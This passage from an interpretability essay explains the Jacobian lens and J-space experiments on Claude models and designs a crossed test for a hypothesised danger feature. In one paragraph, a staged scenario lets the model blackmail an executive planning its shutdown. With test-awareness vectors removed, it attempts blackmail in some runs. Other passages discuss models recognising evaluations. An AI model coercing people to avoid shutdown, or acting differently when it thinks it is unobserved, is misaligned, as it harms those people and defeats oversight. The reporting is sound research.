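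Without a key, researchers depend on people's judgements and face Levinstein and Herrmann's problem again. Clear cases of danger are also ones that people commonly regard as dangerous and that safety leaflets mention. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a partial check for truth probes: they should not label text as true or false when neither applies. Similarly, the danger feature should stay inactive on a multiplication table. Such checks can rule out some rival labels, but several may fit equally well even after the feature has separated every pair of situations with the same next words.

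## Can the content be held, swapped and reused without being said?

The experiments on belief states and truth mostly tested what researchers can read from a model's activations. The conceptual view also requires that the model use this content for more than one purpose, even when it never writes the word for it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, then replaced or removed those directions while the model was doing something else. Unless stated otherwise, their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

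The title refers to a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when many specialised processes can access it. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and its experiments provide evidence about concepts whether or not they do.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. But later layers transform what they receive, so a direction can have a different role in the middle of the model than at the end. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring how later layers, on average, transform a small change in the middle layer's output.

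Let $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A slight change to it alters the final vector at $t$ and at every later token $t'$. The Jacobian matrix $\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}/\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ gives the rate at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over the tokens $t$, over the current and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages resembling the model's training text:

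$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and treat the result as a final vector:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling before the output. This ranks every token in the vocabulary. Each token also gets its own direction at layer $\ell$, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$, which they call its J-lens vector.

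The averaging matters because the same content affects the output differently in different contexts. In this invented example, a small push along one direction changes the scores of two words.

| Context | Change for "danger" | Change for "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has asked what is wrong | 2.0 | 0 |
| A list of hazards is half finished | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A sentence is about to end | 0.6 | −1.5 |
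| A user wants a summary | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0 |

A lens based only on the half-finished list would map this direction to "and". Over all four contexts, the effects on "and" cancel out and the tendency towards "danger" remains. Averaging thus separates what a model could output from what it is about to output, but it could also make the lens miss a direction that matters only in rare contexts.

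A comparison with the tuned lens shows that the difference is real. The tuned lens also uses one linear map per layer, but researchers train it to match the model's output. It predicts the next token best, followed by the logit lens and then the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested all three on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the expected output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on every set. The tuned lens recovered almost none of them on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

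On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. The directions that best predict the next token are therefore not the ones these models use most to work out an answer. This is evidence against the next-token version of the deflationary view.

### The J-space

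The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation vector has numbers, so J-lens vectors can probably be combined to build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such combination, and these components account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

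Most SAE features lie outside the J-space. The share of SAE features whose directions line up with a few J-lens vectors peaks at about 15 per cent, not counting features that mainly promote the next token. Features outside the J-space often track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The lens can also correct a feature's label. It gave the readouts "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the direction of one feature that was most active on technical prose, including passages about neutron capture and a conference on graph algorithms. The passages' subjects alone would have suggested the label "technical exposition", but the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. With the feature suppressed, the model remarked that a staged scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

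To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [\mathbf{v}_s\;\mathbf{v}_r]$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$\mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V\big(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}\big).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two entries. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new activation contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

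### Changing a step the model never writes

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

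Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 per cent. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector already contains some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should work at the same depth.

As the model works out "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the readout in that order. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A tendency to say "63", or some number associated with it, could not produce both answers, so later layers must apply different operations to the number depending on which step it replaces. The lens also revealed a "doubled" vector, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.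 Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

These are the intermediate results that Nanda argued a model should hold in a working memory. Swapping them also helps test whether the J-lens finds the variable itself or only a by-product of it. Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space component carried only 10 to 15 per cent of this representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the representation changed the answer on 28 per cent. This fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so most of that effect had also passed through the J-space.

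Nearly all of this evidence comes from Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. However, the commentary collected in Dehaene and colleagues includes Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, and the Anthropic team has released its code. A result that other groups can check on public models is much less likely to be peculiar to one company's training.

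### One swap and several questions

A concept should also be usable for different kinds of questions. The researchers gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and each time made the same edit inside the model, replacing "France" with "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

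That is right if the copies would lie along different directions. But the researchers made the swap at every token and across a range of layers, so it would also replace several copies that shared a direction. The prompts also contain the word "France", so the vector might only record that this word appeared. The experiment is good evidence that several computations use the same direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents a country. The spider example is better evidence of representation, because the model has to infer the animal from a description.

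Results also varied widely by subject. In 192 trials involving countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the matching answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words. The evidence for a shared variable is therefore strong for countries, but it doesn't show that models use one for every concept they handle well.

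In the same collection of commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that it is unclear what broadcasting a representation would mean in a system without separate modules. A language model may have many circuits that the J-space never affects. That is a problem for the comparison with the brain, but much less of a problem for the conceptual view, which requires a variable to have several uses but doesn't require it to reach every part of the model.

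### Holding a topic in mind while writing about another

In another experiment, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" across a range of layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Nothing from either task appeared in the copied sentence.

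These contents almost never appeared in the J-space when the prompt did not mention them. When the prompt merely mentioned them, they appeared on most trials, nearly as often as when it told the model to concentrate on them. Telling the model not to think about something made little difference compared with just mentioning it, although saying that it was irrelevant reduced its presence. The results are therefore better evidence that a topic can persist while the model writes unrelated text than that the model deliberately keeps it in mind.

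Persistence alone counts against the next-token version, since "orange" doesn't help predict the end of "crookedly". The continuation version can explain persistence, because a topic someone has just mentioned is likely to come up again.

Holding several things at once is less reliable than holding one. Two unrelated topics appeared together in the readout at a single token about as often as chance would predict, but a topic and the result of a calculation rarely did. When one was among the top ten readouts at a token, the other was too 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. The calculation's result reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only task.

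The model can also hold content that doesn't fit the text in front of it. When it was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" appeared much higher in its J-space readout. A probe that distinguished real Python from JavaScript using only information outside the J-space barely moved, whereas real Python code moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The J-space therefore contained what the model had been told to imagine, while other activations still reflected the actual code. So a J-space readout is not always a judgement about the text. A readout of "danger" could reflect a danger in the passage, one the user has asked about, or one the model is only imagining.

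### A Spanish passage that stays Spanish

Predicting text and answering questions about it usually depend on the same facts. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by using passages in a language that the text never named. They gave the model several tasks and swapped one language for another at the question's tokens. The results below are for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

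| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

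The pattern held across eight passages, and the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in every kind of task. The model therefore has "Spanish" in its J-space while it continues the passage, but it does not need that vector to write Spanish. If the model used the vector only to group contexts that continue in Spanish, replacing it should have affected the continuation more than the other tasks.

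But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have recognised the language from the passage. A second experiment made the swap at every token. The model had to continue text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters fit on a line. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed nothing. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46". Numbers now appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

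The failed swap during continuation is unsurprising, because the J-space contained almost nothing to replace. More informatively, the model used the line length to predict text without having it in the J-space, and brought it in when a question required it. Similarly, the model continued a sentence with an adjective, as the grammar required, but the word "adjective" entered the readout only when the question was about parts of speech.

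This complicates the search for the danger feature. A model could hold information about danger in two forms, using one to predict warnings and the other to answer questions about safety. An SAE might find either form, and the same examples could activate both.

### What the model loses without the J-space

To test the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't directly block its answer. When they removed vectors across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

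The model's performance barely changed when it answered multiple-choice questions, judged the sentiment of a text or found an answer in a passage. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse, falling below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held the results that it would otherwise have kept in its activations.

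The ablation left most predictions of ordinary text largely unchanged. It mattered when the next word tended to depend on something the model had worked out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind the name of a species. Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluent text, but its continuations were more generic. So the J-space helps predict text in these cases, as the deflationary view implies.

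Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that the model can still do without the J-space automatic, and the others flexible. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments find, so individual results, such as those for the Spanish passage, are more useful than the general claim.

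### The last layers, planned rhymes and words to avoid

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by their depth in the model. Readouts are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the readouts often show a topic or an intermediate result, and the same word tends to stay near the top over several tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts show the next token instead. During the copying task, for example, "orange" is replaced by "edly", the end of "crookedly". The researchers used several measurements to locate these boundaries, but they have no principled definition of where working content ends and preparation for output begins. Planned output can also appear in the middle layers.

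Rhyming shows this well. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" is already in the readout before the model writes any of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

The next-token version cannot explain how a planned word affects the words written before it. The continuation version fully accounts for this, because the planned word is part of the upcoming text. The readout doesn't distinguish "fight", which the model plans to write, from "spider", which it uses to find a number, so we can tell them apart only by swapping the content and seeing what changes.

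Another experiment separated a word's role in the output from its role in working out what to say. Each prompt suggested a concept without naming it. For example, one described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. In 63 such cases, the researchers removed the J-lens vector for the suggested concept.

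Removing the concept's vector from late layers (75 to 92) made the model less likely to say the word in both tasks. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected naming, but the model said the word it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. Removing the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. So a direction that by definition makes "France" more likely on average can help the model avoid saying "France". If the vector in the earlier layers only promoted the word, removing it should have made the model say the forbidden word less often.

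### Saying a word and using what it stands for

The definition of a J-lens vector fits the deflationary view because it refers only to the text that tends to become more likely when an activation changes, not to spiders, countries or danger. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from this that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when asked would change how it behaves when nobody asks.

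They took partly finished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on answers that appealed to ethical principles. They then tested it without the question. In one test, the model had to summarise a task in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. In a second test, training lowered a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such vectors raised it only to 0.23, so part of the improvement must have another explanation.

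This fits both the deflationary and the conceptual view. A deflationary reader can take it as evidence that possible continuations shape what a model does. The conceptual view adds that the model uses the same representation to talk about honesty and to decide what to report, and the ablation supports that claim, at least for the first test.

Interventions on the J-space have a weakness because its vectors are defined by the words they dispose the model to say. Adding one may only make the model say that word. For example, when the model has silently chosen a sport, replacing the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector makes it answer "rugby". This would happen if the vector held the model's choice, but also if it only promoted the word.

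As with steering towards warnings, the words the model has already written can affect what it does next. In one staged scenario, the model had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model's written reasoning called the situation a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model may have stopped recognising that the scenario was staged, or it may have become less able to write words saying so and then acted on reasoning that lacked them. The swaps that turn "8" into "6" avoid this problem because the model writes nothing between the intervention and the answer.

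The example closest to the danger feature has the same ambiguity. A user mentions having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and says the pain has gone. If the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the readout at the word "is" in that remark includes "safe". If it was 8,000 milligrams, an overdose, the readout includes "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The user has not yet asked for anything. These words could be an assessment of the dose or the start of a warning the model will give in its reply.

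Before assistant training, the model's readouts show only "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point for both doses. Anthropic reports that they contain the warning words only once the model begins to reply. Later training therefore seems to have made the assistant's reaction appear earlier, during the user's message. This fits the suggestion that a danger feature could take on a new function when developers train a model to give advice, but it doesn't show whether the readouts represent the danger or the advice about it.

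### From single tokens to phrases

The J-lens has only one vector per token, so it has none for a phrase like "things that could go wrong". It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues describe two ways to extend it to longer expressions.

For the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a chosen word $w$ would naturally come next. They did this for about 12,700 common words. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_w$ is the average activation at the end of the passages for $w$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average over all the passages, the direction for $w$ is

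$$\mathbf{t}_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_w - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary together, and dividing by it gives less weight to differences that are common anyway. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

This method is almost tailored to finding the features the deflationary view describes, since it collects contexts with the same continuation and finds the direction that distinguishes them. But such a direction can also serve as an intermediate step. The model gave the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer as Russian, but as German when the researchers swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not have this effect. Identifying a direction by the text that follows a context therefore doesn't establish what the model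 uses it for.

On 126 questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens became much worse as the concepts got longer. But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to the answer, and its readouts include some words with no apparent relevance. Researchers also have to choose the expressions beforehand. A template for "things that could go wrong" would start out as a direction for contexts in which someone is about to say that phrase, and in many dangerous situations no one is about to say it.

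The oracle lens uses a second model instead of a list. This model is trained to propose ten short phrases whose directions together reconstruct an activation as closely as possible. On Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variance, after a rescaling like the one above. In the overdose example, they included "that's dangerous!" at the start of the user's next request, before the assistant had replied.

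The phrases look like upcoming text at most tokens, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages they are often comments on the situation. Just before the last line of a faulty function, for example, one phrase named the error that the code would cause, though the model's own continuations at that point contained only the line of code. The oracle lens's training did not distinguish between these kinds of position, so the difference probably comes from the activations. If so, a readout may look like a prediction or an assessment depending on where in the text researchers take it.

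Even with phrases, a readout is an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. The label "things that could go wrong" describes a relation between a situation and a harm that has not happened yet. A readout of "oil", "fire" and "might" would suggest that relation, but it would look the same if the model only associated each word separately with the kitchen.

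## A worked test for a feature labelled "things that could go wrong"

Researchers can test whether the hypothetical danger feature tracks dangers or upcoming warnings by writing passages that contain only one of the two. The test below uses such passages, then steers and ablates the feature. Its passages and numbers are fictional, except those from a named study.

### Four kinds of passage

The design crosses two factors: whether the situation is dangerous, and whether a warning or some other caveat is likely to follow.

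| | Caveat likely | Caveat unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Advice column: "A reader leaves her chip pan heating while she lays the table." Reply to a colleague: "You want to install the update an hour before the holiday." | Oblivious narrator: "I left the oil smoking on the hob and went up for a long bath." Maintenance log: "14:10 guard off saw 3. 14:25 saw 3 restarted." |
| **Harmless** | Film review: "The cast is superb and the script is very funny." Free crossword: "Thank you for downloading this puzzle. Please read our terms of use." | Museum leaflet: "The café is on the first floor." Knitting diary: "I chose the blue wool and cast on forty stitches." |

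The narrator hasn't noticed the danger, and the log records only what happened, so neither text is likely to continue with a warning. The film reviewer will probably mention a fault after the praise. The crossword's terms of use will probably disclaim liability for loss or injury, even though doing a crossword isn't dangerous.

The two harmless passages in the caveat column help distinguish between two kinds of prediction. A feature that prepares the model to write "but" or "however" should be active on the film review. A feature for upcoming warnings about harm should be active on the crossword but not on the film review.

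All eight passages end in a full stop, so researchers can measure the feature's activation on the same token each time. A real test would need hundreds of passages, with several genres in every cell, or a feature for maintenance logs could look like a feature for danger. It would also need matched pairs, such as two copies of a log that differ only in whether the guard is still on the saw.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a pair of this kind, using the remark about Tylenol with the safe dose and with the overdose. In the later layers, activation along a direction for "terrified" was higher for the overdose, while the early layers showed no clear difference. The pair controls for wording, but a warning is still more likely after the overdose.

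### Measuring whether a caveat is coming

The test can't rely on its designer's guess about what will follow, because the model's predictions may differ. Researchers can have the model write 200 continuations of each passage, 100 tokens long, sampling each token in proportion to its probability. Another model then marks where the first caveat begins in each continuation, and people check some of its labels. Researchers calculate the share of continuations in which a caveat begins within 1, 10 and 100 tokens. For the next token, they can also add up the model's probabilities for words such as "But" and "However".

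If the true share is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 3.5 percentage points with 200 continuations and 16 percentage points with 10.

| Passage | Dangerous | Within 1 token | Within 10 | Within 100 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice column | yes | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 7.0 |
| Reply to a colleague | yes | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 6.5 |
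| Oblivious narrator | yes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| Maintenance log | yes | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Film review | no | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Free crossword | no | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Museum leaflet | no | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Knitting diary | no | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The three windows correspond to different versions of the deflationary view. If the feature only summarises the next token, its activation should follow the one-token share. If it groups passages that lead to a caveat fairly soon, its activation should follow the share for one of the longer windows.

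### Regressing activation on both factors

Let $D_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, let $W_i$ be its share of caveats within 100 tokens, and let $a_i$ be the feature's activation. The regression finds the values of $\beta$ that make the errors $\varepsilon_i$ as small as possible, in total squared size, in

$$a_i = \beta_0 + \beta_D D_i + \beta_W W_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

In this data set, $W$ averages 0.5 for both the dangerous and the harmless passages, so each coefficient can be worked out separately. The dangerous passages have an average activation of 6.0 and the harmless ones 1.0, which gives $\beta_D = 5.0$. The coefficient for caveats is

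$$\beta_W = \frac{\sum_i (W_i - 0.5)\,a_i}{\sum_i (W_i - 0.5)^2} = \frac{2.0}{1.0} = 2.0 ,$$

and $\beta_0$ comes out at 0.

When two passages are equally likely to lead to a caveat, the feature's activation is about 5 higher on the dangerous one. Raising the probability of a caveat from 0 to 1 adds only 2. The danger coefficient $\beta_D$ is similar with the shorter windows, at 5.2 for 10 tokens and 5.5 for one. If the feature had tracked upcoming caveats, $\beta_D$ would have been near 0, and the film review would have activated the feature much more than the narrator's bath.

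The two coefficients could also hide a feature that is active only when a danger is about to lead to a warning. To check, researchers can compare the effect of a likely caveat in dangerous and harmless passages. Here, a likely caveat goes with activation that is 1.5 higher in the dangerous passages and 1.3 higher in the harmless ones, so the effect hardly depends on danger.

A defender of the continuation version can reply that caveats are the wrong continuations to count. The narrator's story may well end in a fire, and the feature could be grouping passages that lead to accidents. Researchers can add a third variable, the share of continuations in which someone is harmed. The maintenance log is useful here because it probably continues with more times and machine numbers rather than an accident.

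### When danger and warnings go together

In ordinary text the factors are far from balanced. Suppose caveats follow 85 per cent of dangerous passages and 15 per cent of harmless ones. The same feature would then differ between the two groups by $5.0 + 2.0 \times 0.7 = 6.4$, and anyone who ignored caveats would attribute the whole difference to danger. A feature that tracks only caveats, with $\beta_D = 0$ and $\beta_W = 7$, would still differ by 4.9.

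Including both factors in the regression corrects this in principle, but makes the estimate less precise. If the factors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of $\beta_D$ is $1/(1-r^2)$ times its value in a balanced design. In this example, if the share of caveats has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, the correlation is 0.96 and the standard error is 3.6 times as large. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016), a paper on choosing experimental stimuli, recommends including such confounds in the regression and also balancing the stimuli beforehand. It warns that each added variable reduces statistical power.

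Noise in the caveat share causes a worse problem. If $\kappa$ is the proportion of the variance within each group that reflects real differences between passages, and $\delta$ is the gap between the groups' average shares, the regression on noisy shares gives

$$\hat\beta_W \approx \kappa\,\beta_W, \qquad \hat\beta_D \approx \beta_D + (1-\kappa)\,\beta_W\,\delta .$$

For the feature that follows only caveats, with $\delta = 0.7$ and 10 continuations per passage, $\kappa$ is about 0.46 and the regression finds a danger coefficient of about 2.6, although the true value is 0. With 200 continuations, the spurious coefficient falls to about 0.3. Adding more passages doesn't reduce it. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also found, in simulations with a noisy control variable, that the remaining bias stayed flat as the sample grew. *A Class of Semiparametric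 Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) points out that tests relying on such a variable also produce too many false positives. In a balanced design, $\delta$ is 0, so noise weakens the caveat coefficient but doesn't inflate the danger coefficient.

Regression is therefore a poor substitute for writing the missing passages. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) used a large, respected survey to "prove" a highly implausible hypothesis about drug use, even after regressing out more than 20 confounding variables.

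### Published crossed designs

The closest precedent is a study of whether models can tell when they are being tested. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, but the two also differ in layout. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied a prompt's purpose and format independently. Another model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test served as evaluation prompts in a casual format.

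| Prompts | Flagged as evaluation by the usual probe | Flagged by a probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was trained on only the two cells in which purpose and format agree, and it learned the format. The other probe shows that the activations contain something that separates the two purposes, but it is unclear what. All the ordinary requests, and none of the evaluation prompts, came from one collection of chats, so this probe may have learned to recognise the collection. Devbunova acknowledges that some cells rely on proxies and that she tested only one model. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites the result as a reason for its own controls on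 prompt format.

Sofroniew and colleagues varied a character's emotion and whether the character's words expressed it. A probe for 15 emotions identified the right one 71 per cent of the time when the character expressed it, 76 per cent when the character hid it, and 39 per cent when the conversation was on a neutral topic. Chance is about 7 per cent. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The danger feature is less likely to have this problem because the SAE isn't trained on the test passages.

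Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by using requests that the model had misjudged, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. They also separated the two by fine-tuning models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but the activations at the end of those requests still clustered with those for harmful requests. Researchers could likewise fine-tune a model to stop giving warnings and check whether the danger feature remains active on the same passages.

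### Steering without room for a warning

Steering the model towards warnings can't distinguish the two views, so the causal test needs a task in which the model can't give a warning. Suppose the prompt describes two routes, "Plan A takes the north road" and "Plan B takes the south road", and asks the model to choose one by answering with a single letter. Researchers add the feature's direction only at the tokens that describe one plan. If the feature represents danger, the model should tend to avoid that plan, whether it is labelled A or B.

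Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 64 activities. For every pair, they compared the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B" and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then steered the model at the tokens of half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303.

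The "hostile" result is also a reason for caution, since it shows that a model can avoid an option for reasons other than danger. Asking the model to choose a safety margin is a more specific test, because danger should raise the answers to some questions and lower the answers to others.

| Task | Unsteered | Danger feature | Unrelated feature of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Plan A, steering on Plan A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
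| Probability of Plan A, steering on Plan B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Minutes to allow for a drive | 50 | 65 | 51 |
| Greatest load for a shelf, in kilograms | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Pages in a booklet of 24 pages | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In this fictional table, steering raises the number of minutes and lowers the load. A feature that only made large numbers or words of caution more likely couldn't do both. The booklet question tests whether the model can still read its prompt.

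If steering had no effect, the conclusion would be less clear. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) built a direction for Gemma-2-9B from the difference between words such as "danger" and "hazard" and words such as "safety" and "shelter". Steering with it had little effect on the model's choices between gambles, while directions fitted to the model's own choices or valuations had a much larger effect. A direction for danger vocabulary may therefore have little influence on decisions, or gambles for money may be a poor test of it. The paper's prompts, which ask for a letter, a rating from 1 to 7 or a single amount, would also suit a test of the danger feature.

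A test at one layer could also miss a feature that the model uses. Zhu and colleagues could change ratings of risky behaviour most easily by intervening in earlier layers, and choices by intervening in later ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of refusals in a multilingual model, found that the middle layers separated harmful from harmless requests along a harm direction. The change that accompanied a refusal was largest in late layers and almost perpendicular to that direction. When the researchers added the harm direction at a single middle layer, its effect disappeared before the output.

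### Ablating the feature where danger matters

For the ablation, we use a prompt where the model has to infer a danger to answer a question about something else. Suppose Ines has time for one stop before noon. Her cousin is opening a bakery on the north road. On the south road, two of a footbridge's supporting cables have snapped, a group of schoolchildren is due to cross at half past eleven, and Ines has the key to the gate. We ask the model which road she takes. The answer "south" contains no warning, but it depends on inferring what could happen to the children.

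Researchers set the feature to zero throughout the passage and leave everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the SAE can't rebuild. They then compare this question with an easier one about the same passage, such as which road the bakery is on. If accuracy across many such stories fell from 92 to 61 per cent on the questions that depend on danger, but only from 97 to 96 on the others, the model would be using the feature to work out what matters. If neither accuracy changed, other features might be supplying the same information.

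### What each view predicts

The continuation version needs one column for a feature that groups passages by upcoming caveats and another for a feature that may group them by any later text, because the first makes clearer predictions.

| Step | Next-token version | Continuation version: caveats within 100 tokens | Continuation version: any later text | Conceptual view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, caveat likely | active if the caveat is imminent | active | active | active |
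| No danger, caveat unlikely | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Danger, caveat unlikely | inactive | inactive | active if other later text differs | active |
| No danger, caveat likely | active if the caveat is imminent | active | could be either | inactive |
| Regression | only the one-token share matters | only the 100-token share matters | danger may matter | danger matters at equal shares |
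| Steering in free text | more warnings | more warnings | more warnings | more warnings |
| Steering a plan or a margin | no consistent effect | no consistent effect | an effect if answers count as later text | the model avoids the plan and widens the margin |
| Ablation where danger matters | no effect | no effect | worse if answers count as later text | worse, unless other features compensate |

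The compatibility view has no column because it makes the same predictions as the conceptual view for a model that predicts text well enough. For a weaker model, it allows any of the other patterns.

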